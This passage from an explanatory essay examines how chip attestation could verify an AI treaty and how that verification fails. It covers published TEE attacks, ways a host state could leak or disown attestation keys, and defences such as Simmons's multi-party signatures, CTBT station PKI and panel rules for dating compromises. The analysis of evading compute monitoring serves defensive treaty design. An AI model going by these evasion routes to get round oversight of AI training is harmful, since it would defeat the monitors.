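Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said such physical attacks remained out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigation. SecurityWeek reported that both companies had responded the same way to WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks on machines with an older type of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't solve the problem on current processors.

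TEE.fail is a problem for any rule based on dates. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, notes that Intel didn't give the attack a number in the public catalogue of security flaws. If Intel considers the attack out of scope, it has no reason to revoke the keys, and software that waits for a revocation date will keep accepting reports from the affected machines. The post also says the attack works on every processor with TDX since the fourth generation of Xeon server chips, so the key in any of these chips could have been extracted as early as the day the owner got the chip.

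Flaws that a company does consider in scope are better documented. Intel (2026) announced on 11 August that it was releasing microcode for a flaw in TDX on some Xeon 6 processors. The advisory gives a treaty body a publication date and a list of affected products. However, the flaw's catalogue number is from 2025, which suggests that Intel had known about it for months.

DDRop, the attack on TDX that De Meulemeester and colleagues published in September 2026, makes a compromise even harder to date. The attacker needs one brief visit to the machine and can do the rest later through software. The researchers switched a victim's virtual machine into a mode that let them copy its memory, then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation status did not change. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the device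 used in the attack costs under $200. Because DDRop doesn't extract the key, the treaty body would have to date the visit rather than the theft of a key.

Another 2026 result, from a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, showed that even if no key has been stolen, a customer can receive a genuine report from a sound machine while connected to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that the team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection and none prevented this. Because the weakness is in the protocol, a treaty body that used it would have to doubt from the first day which machine its reports described.

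### Looking for earlier attacks after Heartbleed

Once a flaw is public, investigators can search old records for signs that somebody used it earlier. They tried this after Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used to encrypt their connections. Heartbleed could expose data from a server's memory, possibly including the private key. The digital rights group EFF wrote that the flaw had threatened some sites since 2011, but it became public only on 7 April 2014.

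Ordinary logs did not help because an attack left nothing abnormal in them, according to the flaw's official website, quoted in Netresec's *PCAP or it didn't happen*. Investigators needed recordings of the network traffic, which few organisations keep.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California kept recordings of its network traffic. Researchers searched these, along with recordings from two other research networks and a decoy server on Amazon's cloud, and found no attempt to use Heartbleed before it became public. The first attempt they found came about 21 hours afterwards. They concluded that nobody had been scanning the internet widely for vulnerable servers during the periods the recordings covered.

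The laboratory only had recordings from two months in early 2012, two months in early 2013 and the roughly eleven weeks before the disclosure in 2014, which together cover less than a quarter of the time between the start of 2012 and the disclosure. An attacker who picked a few valuable targets could also have left these networks alone.

Another archive did contain messages that matched the published attack. Terrence Koeman, a network operator, found them in traffic from November 2013 that he had stored on magnetic tape. EFF considered this troubling. The messages came from a group of computers that had been trying to record conversations in online chat rooms, which EFF thought made more sense for an intelligence agency than for ordinary criminals. EFF was more doubtful about a second report of early attacks, because a security company's scanning program could have produced the same pattern.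 It asked other operators to check their archives before anyone drew a firm conclusion.

A single tape moved the earliest suspected Heartbleed attack back by five months, but the decoy server, which had been recording since the month of that suspected attack, had recorded no attacks. Investigators could learn this much because Heartbleed attacks crossed someone else's network.

Revocation lists would have been a poor source for these dates. Among popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after the disclosure, only 10.1% replaced their certificates within a month, and only 19% of those revoked the old ones, so issuers recorded no date for most of the exposed keys.

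### Extraction in the owner's laboratory

A state can extract keys from its own chips without crossing anyone else's network, so the only logs are its own. Its engineers can take an accelerator offline, copy its key in a laboratory and put it back. If the method leaves no marks, the chip looks and works as it did before. The state may then leave the copied key unused for a year, and the first report it signs with that key will have a valid signature and plausible contents.

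Outsiders know that the key could not have been extracted before the flaw entered the chip. If the state makes a mistake that somebody notices, they may also have a latest possible date. For State A, these dates are 1 January of Year 1 and 1 July of Year 2, and the key could have been extracted at any time in the 546 days between them.

Public research gives some idea of which part of that range is more likely. Discoveries tend to come in clusters, presumably because researchers read the same papers and buy the same equipment. The two teams that found Foreshadow reported it within three weeks of each other, and two independent groups published WireTap and Battering RAM shortly before TEE.fail. If State A's engineers follow the open literature, they probably learned to extract the keys late in the range. But a government laboratory may be years ahead. We can't settle this from known cases,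 because a flaw's lifetime becomes known only when somebody publishes it. Heartbleed lasted more than two years and AMD's problem with Milan about five. A flaw that a government has kept secret for ten years isn't among the published cases, so their average lifetime will be too short.

The treaty body can at least calculate how much the assumption about when extraction happened matters. If extraction was equally likely on every day of the range, the chance that State A had the keys is about 13% by 10 March of Year 1 and 67% by the end of that year. If the chance of extraction rose steadily from zero, as it might if State A's engineers were improving, these figures fall to 1.6% and 45%. The 5% estimate for March of Year 1 in the earlier Bayes' rule example lies between the two results, and nothing in the reports supports one assumption over the other. For the whole of Year 1, both assumptions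 leave a large chance that the keys had leaked before the finding, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats 1 July of Year 2 as the invalidity date just because the first trace dates from then.

### Records that would narrow the range

A record of who had physical access to each chip would be the most useful. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of attestation have responded to TEE.fail by accepting reports only from a list of processors known to be in secure places. A treaty body could similarly accept reports only from State A's declared accelerators. A key extracted from some other chip, bought anonymously and taken apart in a laboratory, would be useless for forging those reports, so State A would need physical access to the declared chips themselves.

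If cameras and seals covered those chips, an attacker who needed physical access could have extracted the key only on days when somebody opened a machine, took one away for repair or interrupted the footage. That might reduce 546 possible days to a dozen. The coverage would have to be nearly complete, because De Meulemeester and colleagues needed only a brief visit. It would also have to begin at the factory, since they list tampering during delivery as one way to gain access. Cameras and seals would not help against an attack like Foreshadow, which uses only software.

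Records of the firmware on each chip help date the compromise when an update introduced the flaw. If State A's chips had been sound until an update on 1 February of Year 2, the earliest possible date of compromise would be 13 months later, and this flaw could not have affected the Year 1 finding. Here the flaw was in the chips from the start, so the records don't narrow the range.

The monitor could also take some accelerators out of service at random every few months and keep them under seal. If researchers later found a way to detect extraction, inspectors could examine chips from each period to see when signs of it first appeared. The sample needn't be large. If State A had tampered with 10% of its chips by October of Year 1, a sample of 30 from that month would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. However, some extraction methods may leave no signs, and State A would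 want compensation for the chips.

Finally, a treaty could require chip makers to deposit a sealed, timestamped copy of every flaw report on the day they receive it. For Foreshadow, this would have shown the treaty body that Intel and two groups of researchers knew more than seven months before the public did. The treaty body could then have asked who else had received an early warning. A deposit would not reveal a flaw that State A's engineers had found and kept secret.

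## Who gains when old evidence is put in doubt?

If nobody can prove when a key leaked, a state can claim whatever date suits it and probably get away with it. Some false claims will become worth making whichever of the four views the treaty body adopts.

Suppose inspectors learn in Year 3 that a program State A had registered as a climate model was really training a forbidden AI model. State A's chips had been reporting the program's hash every day since 10 March of Year 1. Those genuine reports are now evidence against State A, which would much rather they were worthless. In other scenarios, State A has nothing to hide, or State B is the one with a reason to mislead.

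| Party | View it would favour | False claim that would help it |
|---|---|---|
| Host that cheated and wants to disown its reports | Discard everything | The key leaked before the incriminating reports |
| Host that complied and wants to keep its record | Keep what predates the compromise, or leave closed findings alone | The key leaked later than it did, or never |
| Monitor that wants to reopen a finding | Discard everything | The key leaked before or during the year in question |
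| Monitor that wants to avoid a crisis | Leave closed findings alone | Nobody had the key before its revocation, and the trace of misuse was a glitch |

A host that forged clean reports would defend the old evidence just as a compliant host would, because both want to keep their records. A compliant host also has a reason to hide a key theft. If State A's security service discovers in Year 2 that a foreign spy copied the keys in February of Year 1, State A may keep quiet because it could lose its Year 1 finding by reporting the theft.

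Weighing the reports alongside other evidence benefits whoever has the most other evidence. That could be State A if it kept its training records, or State B if it has intercepted messages that nobody else can check.

An early date for the key compromise helps both a State A that wants to disown its reports and a State B that wants to reopen the finding. State A would lose its clean reports too, but "no conclusion" is a much better result for it than a finding of violation. If both states agree on an early date, the treaty body shouldn't take that as confirmation.

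Governments have disputed the reliability of verification evidence before. From 1982 to 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated how to verify two treaties that limited nuclear explosions. According to van der Vink and Paine, American opponents of a test ban wanted nuclear testing to continue, so they misrepresented the uncertainties in US monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw in seismic verification. The opponents would presumably describe this differently, but the dispute began without a leaked key.

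A monitor that wants to avoid a dispute will be tempted to accept an innocent explanation for a failed check. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for checking AI data centres, points out that a failed hash check could mean cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. It argues that deterrence weakens if monitors readily accept malfunction as an excuse, but that false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if they treat every bug as a violation.

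### Leaking one's own key

State A could also create the doubt itself, by publishing its own key or pretending to have lost it, and then disowning whatever the key signed. In the climate-model case it might go like this:

1. State A extracts the keys from its chips and posts them online anonymously.
2. The manufacturer revokes them.
3. State A announces that State B used the leaked keys to forge the climate-model reports and slipped them into the monitor's files.
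4. The treaty body checks the signatures, which pass, as they would if State A's story were true.

A timestamp from March of Year 1 would disprove this version, so State A would have to claim that the thief had the keys from the beginning and did nothing with them for two years. This is less plausible, but nobody can rule it out.

State A would find it awkward to say it had lost an attestation key, because it should never have had the key. Before 1 September of Year 3, it would also need to explain how the key got out of a chip in its own building. After that date, the published flaw is a sufficient explanation, and State A doesn't need to leak anything.

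### Publishing old email keys

Some cryptographers recommend the same trick for a better purpose. Mail providers sign outgoing messages using DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), and the receiving server checks the signature against the provider's public key. This stops spammers from impersonating other senders, and the signature only has to be verifiable for a few hours or days to do that. But the signature stays in the mailbox, and people archive the old public keys, so a thief who steals the mailbox years later can prove that the messages are genuine. In 2016, WikiLeaks used DKIM signatures to authenticate emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

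Green (2020), in *Ok Google*, asked Google to replace its DKIM keys regularly and publish the retired private keys. Anyone could then forge an old email from any Google user, so a valid signature on an old email would prove nothing and stolen mail would be less useful to a blackmailer. Green also suggested that somebody might already have stolen the old keys, in which case keeping them secret only helps the thief forge emails that everybody believes. He replied to people who like being able to authenticate politicians' leaked emails that the same proof can be used against victims who did nothing wrong.

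Publishing the key doesn't help with an email that the thief published or timestamped beforehand. Green accepted this but thought it mattered little, because the main danger is a thief who breaks in once and takes years of old mail. Under a treaty, though, the monitor receives every report on the day the chip signs it and can timestamp it straight away, which makes early timestamping the treaty body's main defence.

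Replacing keys often is harder than it sounds. Specter, Park and Green, in *KeyForge*, note that providers often change DKIM keys by hand, which risks mistakes, and that other servers keep copies of the old records for a while. They designed signatures that become forgeable by themselves. In one of their two systems, TimeForge, the sender of a message *m* at time *t* attaches a proof of the statement

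"the sender signed *m*, or I have an official timestamp later than *t* + Δ",

without revealing which half is true. Until the delay Δ has passed, only the sender can make the proof. Afterwards an official timestamp is available to everyone, so anyone can make it, and it no longer says anything about the sender.

People who run their own mail servers can already use a tool released in *DKIM* (diziet, 2023) to change their signing keys and publish the old ones automatically.

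The email proposal is more honest than State A's leak would be, because a mail provider would publish its keys openly, while State A would have to fake a theft. Email users also never asked for signatures that last for years, whereas State A would have joined a treaty that depends on them.

### Three keys in a borehole

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on this problem from the early 1970s. The United States wanted to put seismometers in boreholes in the Soviet Union to check that it was not testing nuclear weapons. The data needed protection against forgery because the Soviet Union would control everything around the boreholes. The Soviet Union, for its part, wanted to read the data to be sure that the instruments sent only what the treaty allowed.

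Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* describes how, in 1972, he and two colleagues had the instruments send readable data with a short authentication code, made with a secret key that only the Americans knew. The Soviets would get the key afterwards and could then check that the code hid no message. Public-key cryptography later removed the wait, because the instruments would use a private American key and the Soviets would have the matching public key from the start.

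But the Americans could then forge data themselves. If a seismometer recorded an explosion, Moscow could say that Washington had made up the data, and Washington couldn't prove otherwise. This would matter a great deal if the United States wanted to convince the United Nations, but it wouldn't matter if the United States only needed to convince itself, for example before resuming its own tests, as it had in 1962 after the Soviet Union broke a moratorium.

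Simmons's solution was to have several parties sign the same data. With State A as host, State B as monitor and a neutral arbiter, it works as follows:

1. Each party builds its own signing device and gives it a private key that nobody else knows.
2. Each party shares the matching public key with the other two.
3. The devices go down the borehole with the seismometer.
4. The data, together with the station number, date and message number, pass through all three devices in turn.
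5. Anyone with the three public keys can reverse the three operations, read the data, and check that the station number, date and message number are right.

If *d* is the data and *E* is the operation each device performs with its private key, the result for one possible order of the devices is

*c* = *E*(arbiter, *E*(State B, *E*(State A, *d*))).

A forger needs all three private keys, held by State A, State B and the arbiter. If State A publishes its key to disown an incriminating reading, State B still lacks the arbiter's key, so it couldn't have forged the reading and State A's excuse fails. With only the two states' devices, the excuse would work, at least on outsiders, because State B could combine the leaked key with its own.

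Sandia also considered a single key made from secret contributions by all three parties. It chose separate devices instead because the parties could agree on the mathematics but would not trust each other's equipment. The devices can use different signature schemes.

In his 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons listed the finished design's guarantees. Forging data without detection would require all the parties to collude. No party acting alone can reduce the others' confidence in the data. The parties don't have to keep any data secret from each other, and an outside arbiter can be sure that the data are authentic. He called this a "complete technical solution", assuming that the sensors work and that tampering with their data is the only way to cheat.

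### What survives a leak

| Private keys that have leaked | Who could forge data | What the old data are worth |
|---|---|---|
| State A's | State B and the arbiter together | Still convincing, unless those two might be colluding |
| State A's and the arbiter's | State B alone | State B knows what is true but can't prove it to anyone else |
| All three | Anyone | Only what timestamps or other evidence can support |

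The middle row was Simmons's worst case for the monitor. If everyone else conspires against the monitor, it is in the same position as when it held the only key.

When all three keys have leaked, the treaty body has the same problem as with State A's chips. Unless two of the parties were colluding, it can still use data that provably existed before the second leak. After that leak, the party whose key was still secret could combine it with the two leaked keys and forge evidence alone. This is better than relying on a single key, but someone still has to establish when the leaks happened.

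The protection depends on the keys leaking independently. Suppose each device has a 10% chance of leaking its key within ten years. If the devices are independent, the chance that all three keys leak is 0.1%, and the chance that at least two leak, which would let one party forge alone, is 2.8%. If all three keys sit in the same flawed chip, one extraction exposes them all, so both chances rise to 10%. Three separate chips of the same design are hardly better. If a manufacturer offered each government its own key inside one accelerator, the three signatures would therefore be no more secure than one.

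Simmons's assumption about the sensors also fails for accelerators. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* describes the seismometers as sealed in a steel tube in a concrete-filled hole, where they would probably detect any tampering. An accelerator, by contrast, sits in State A's building and measures its own software. If State A forges a chip's report and sends it through devices belonging to State B and the arbiter, those devices will sign it. Their signatures prove that the report passed through them with a certain date and number. That would stop State A from disowning the climate-model reports, but it wouldn't show that any of State A's clean reports were true.

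Anderson also mentions a simpler way to disown a signature. A government could say that the official in charge of the key had defected, and that the signature was therefore a forgery. To prevent this, the seismic package was to generate its keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever knew them. A key hidden inside a chip gives similar protection until somebody finds a way to extract it.

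State A might also refuse to have State B's device in its data centre, because the device's signatures could leak secrets. Anderson traces this worry to an American plan under President Carter to move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor at each silo would report only whether it held a missile. But some signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, and a rigged device can try different numbers until the signature contains ten chosen bits, which are enough to identify a silo. This takes about a thousand tries. The remedy is a signature scheme with no randomness, such as a suitable form of RSA.

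### What test-ban stations do

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but much of its planned network of 337 stations, which listen for explosions and sample the air for radioactive material, is already operating. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos, at Sandia, advised that a treaty with many members should use public-key signatures at every critical station. Coram, Hymel and colleagues explain in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* that with a shared secret key, anyone who can check a message can also forge one. In a treaty with more than a hundred members, a shared key would therefore allow many parties to forge data.

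In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), Draelos also recommended signing the commands sent to stations, protecting the sensors against tampering and archiving recent data. He named the International Data Centre, which receives the stations' data, as a possible single point of failure. Craft followed with a key management plan similar to commercial certificate systems in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*.

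The network adopted much of this. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes stations that generate their keys inside a security token, and revocation lists that record the dates for which certificates were valid. The data centre doesn't use data with a failed signature to detect explosions. Courses such as CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, held in April 2026, teach station operators to generate keys and install certificates.

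The same month, CTBTO's *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026) invited bids to replace the whole certificate system. Bidders must sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the technical terms, so outsiders can't tell from the tender how the new system will treat data signed with a key that later turns out to have leaked. The contractor must transfer existing certificates to the new system. If the revocation history is lost in the transfer, later disputes about old signatures will be much harder to settle.

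An explosion shakes the ground at many stations in the test-ban network, and analysts compare each station's signals with the rest. *Putting the CTBT into practice* notes that this overlap adds to the assurance that nobody has altered data to hide an explosion. If one station's key leaked, a forger would have to make its data agree with records from stations in other countries. No treaty on chips could copy this check, because no other devices record what State A's accelerators ran.

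### The Red Box

In nuclear weapons inspections, unlike at most seismic stations, the host may need to remove secrets from the data before the monitor sees it. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes the Red Box, a device that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was developing for this purpose. The box, which uses both secret and public keys, verifies that readings came from authentic monitoring equipment, then signs them and sends them to the host. The host reviews the readings, redacts them if necessary, and forwards them to the monitor, who can still be confident that they are authentic.

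The design probably uses both kinds of key so that the sensors can use secret keys while the box does the more demanding public-key work. Coram and colleagues explain that secret-key cryptography needs much less computing power, so a sensor can run for years on a battery, and that its simpler electronics are easier to inspect for hidden features.

A similar box could let State A hide the names of its AI models while keeping the rest of a report verifiable, but it would also concentrate the risk. A forger who obtains a sensor's secret key can feed the box false readings, which the box will sign, and one who obtains the box's own private key doesn't need the sensors. The Red Box protects the host's secrets, and Simmons's chain guards against a host disowning its data, so a treaty might benefit from both.

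Numbering messages takes little extra work. In the sensor protocol that Sandia National Laboratories (2019) describes, devices sign all data at the source, number each message in order, and destroy their private key if anyone opens the case. Someone who steals a key and forges an old message has to reuse a number, so if the monitor kept the original, there will be two messages with the same number.

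### Who may declare a key compromised

A treaty could limit false claims by fixing the rules before anyone is under suspicion. Some of these rules already exist for ordinary certificates. The issuer decides whether to revoke a certificate. Some issuers also publish the status of their certificates, as the Polish company Certum sets out in its *Certificate Policy and Certification Practice Statement for TLS Certificates* (2026). The US Department of State's certificate policy requires issuers to give outsiders clear instructions for reporting a suspected key compromise. Mozilla lets an issuer move a revocation date earlier but not later.

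These rules work because an issuer usually doesn't care which of two strangers wins a dispute over an old signature. The company that made State A's chips might care a lot, and so might the government that regulates it. The other things a treaty would need have only been proposed.

The treaty could set different rules for new and old reports. It could let any one of the manufacturer, State A or State B stop the use of a key immediately, since a false alarm would do little harm. Only a standing technical panel could set an invalidity date for reports already on file. State A could then announce a leak at any time, but the announcement alone would not discredit those reports.

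A rule should also prevent a state from disowning a report it delivered itself. If State A sent the climate-model reports through the agreed channel, it vouched for them, even if a thief had a copy of the key. State A could escape the rule only by showing that somebody had broken into its delivery system. To apply the rule, the treaty body needs delivery receipts that State B can't forge, and this may be the best use for Simmons's three keys. Each party would have to make the receipts outside the accelerators, on devices it had built for itself.

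The panel would need a list of acceptable proof:

- **The key can be extracted:** researchers extract one from a sealed sample chip while the panel watches.
- **Somebody has extracted it:** they use State A's key to sign a random number that the panel has just chosen.
- **Somebody misused it:** the panel finds two different reports from one chip with the same message number.

Signing the panel's random number proves only that somebody has the key now, not when they got it. The pair of reports proves slightly more, because a timestamp on the forgery shows that the key had leaked by then. Neither establishes the earliest date the key could have leaked, so State A and State B could both still lie about when it happened.

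The panel should therefore publish a range instead of a single date, and let either side contest either end with evidence. For State A the range would be 1 January of Year 1 to 1 July of Year 2. The panel could then correct a date that was too early, which matters if State B invented the trace or State A planted it. The panel should also test the system before the treaty takes effect, as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends, to learn which faults occur without cheating. A monitor that wanted to avoid a crisis could then blame a problem on a glitch only if the problem resembled a fault the panel had already seen.

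A deadline for contesting the range is harder to choose. Without one, State B could keep returning with new traces for years, but a deadline would let a state avoid a challenge by hiding the evidence until it had passed. The deadline should therefore probably not protect a party that knew about a leak and concealed it.
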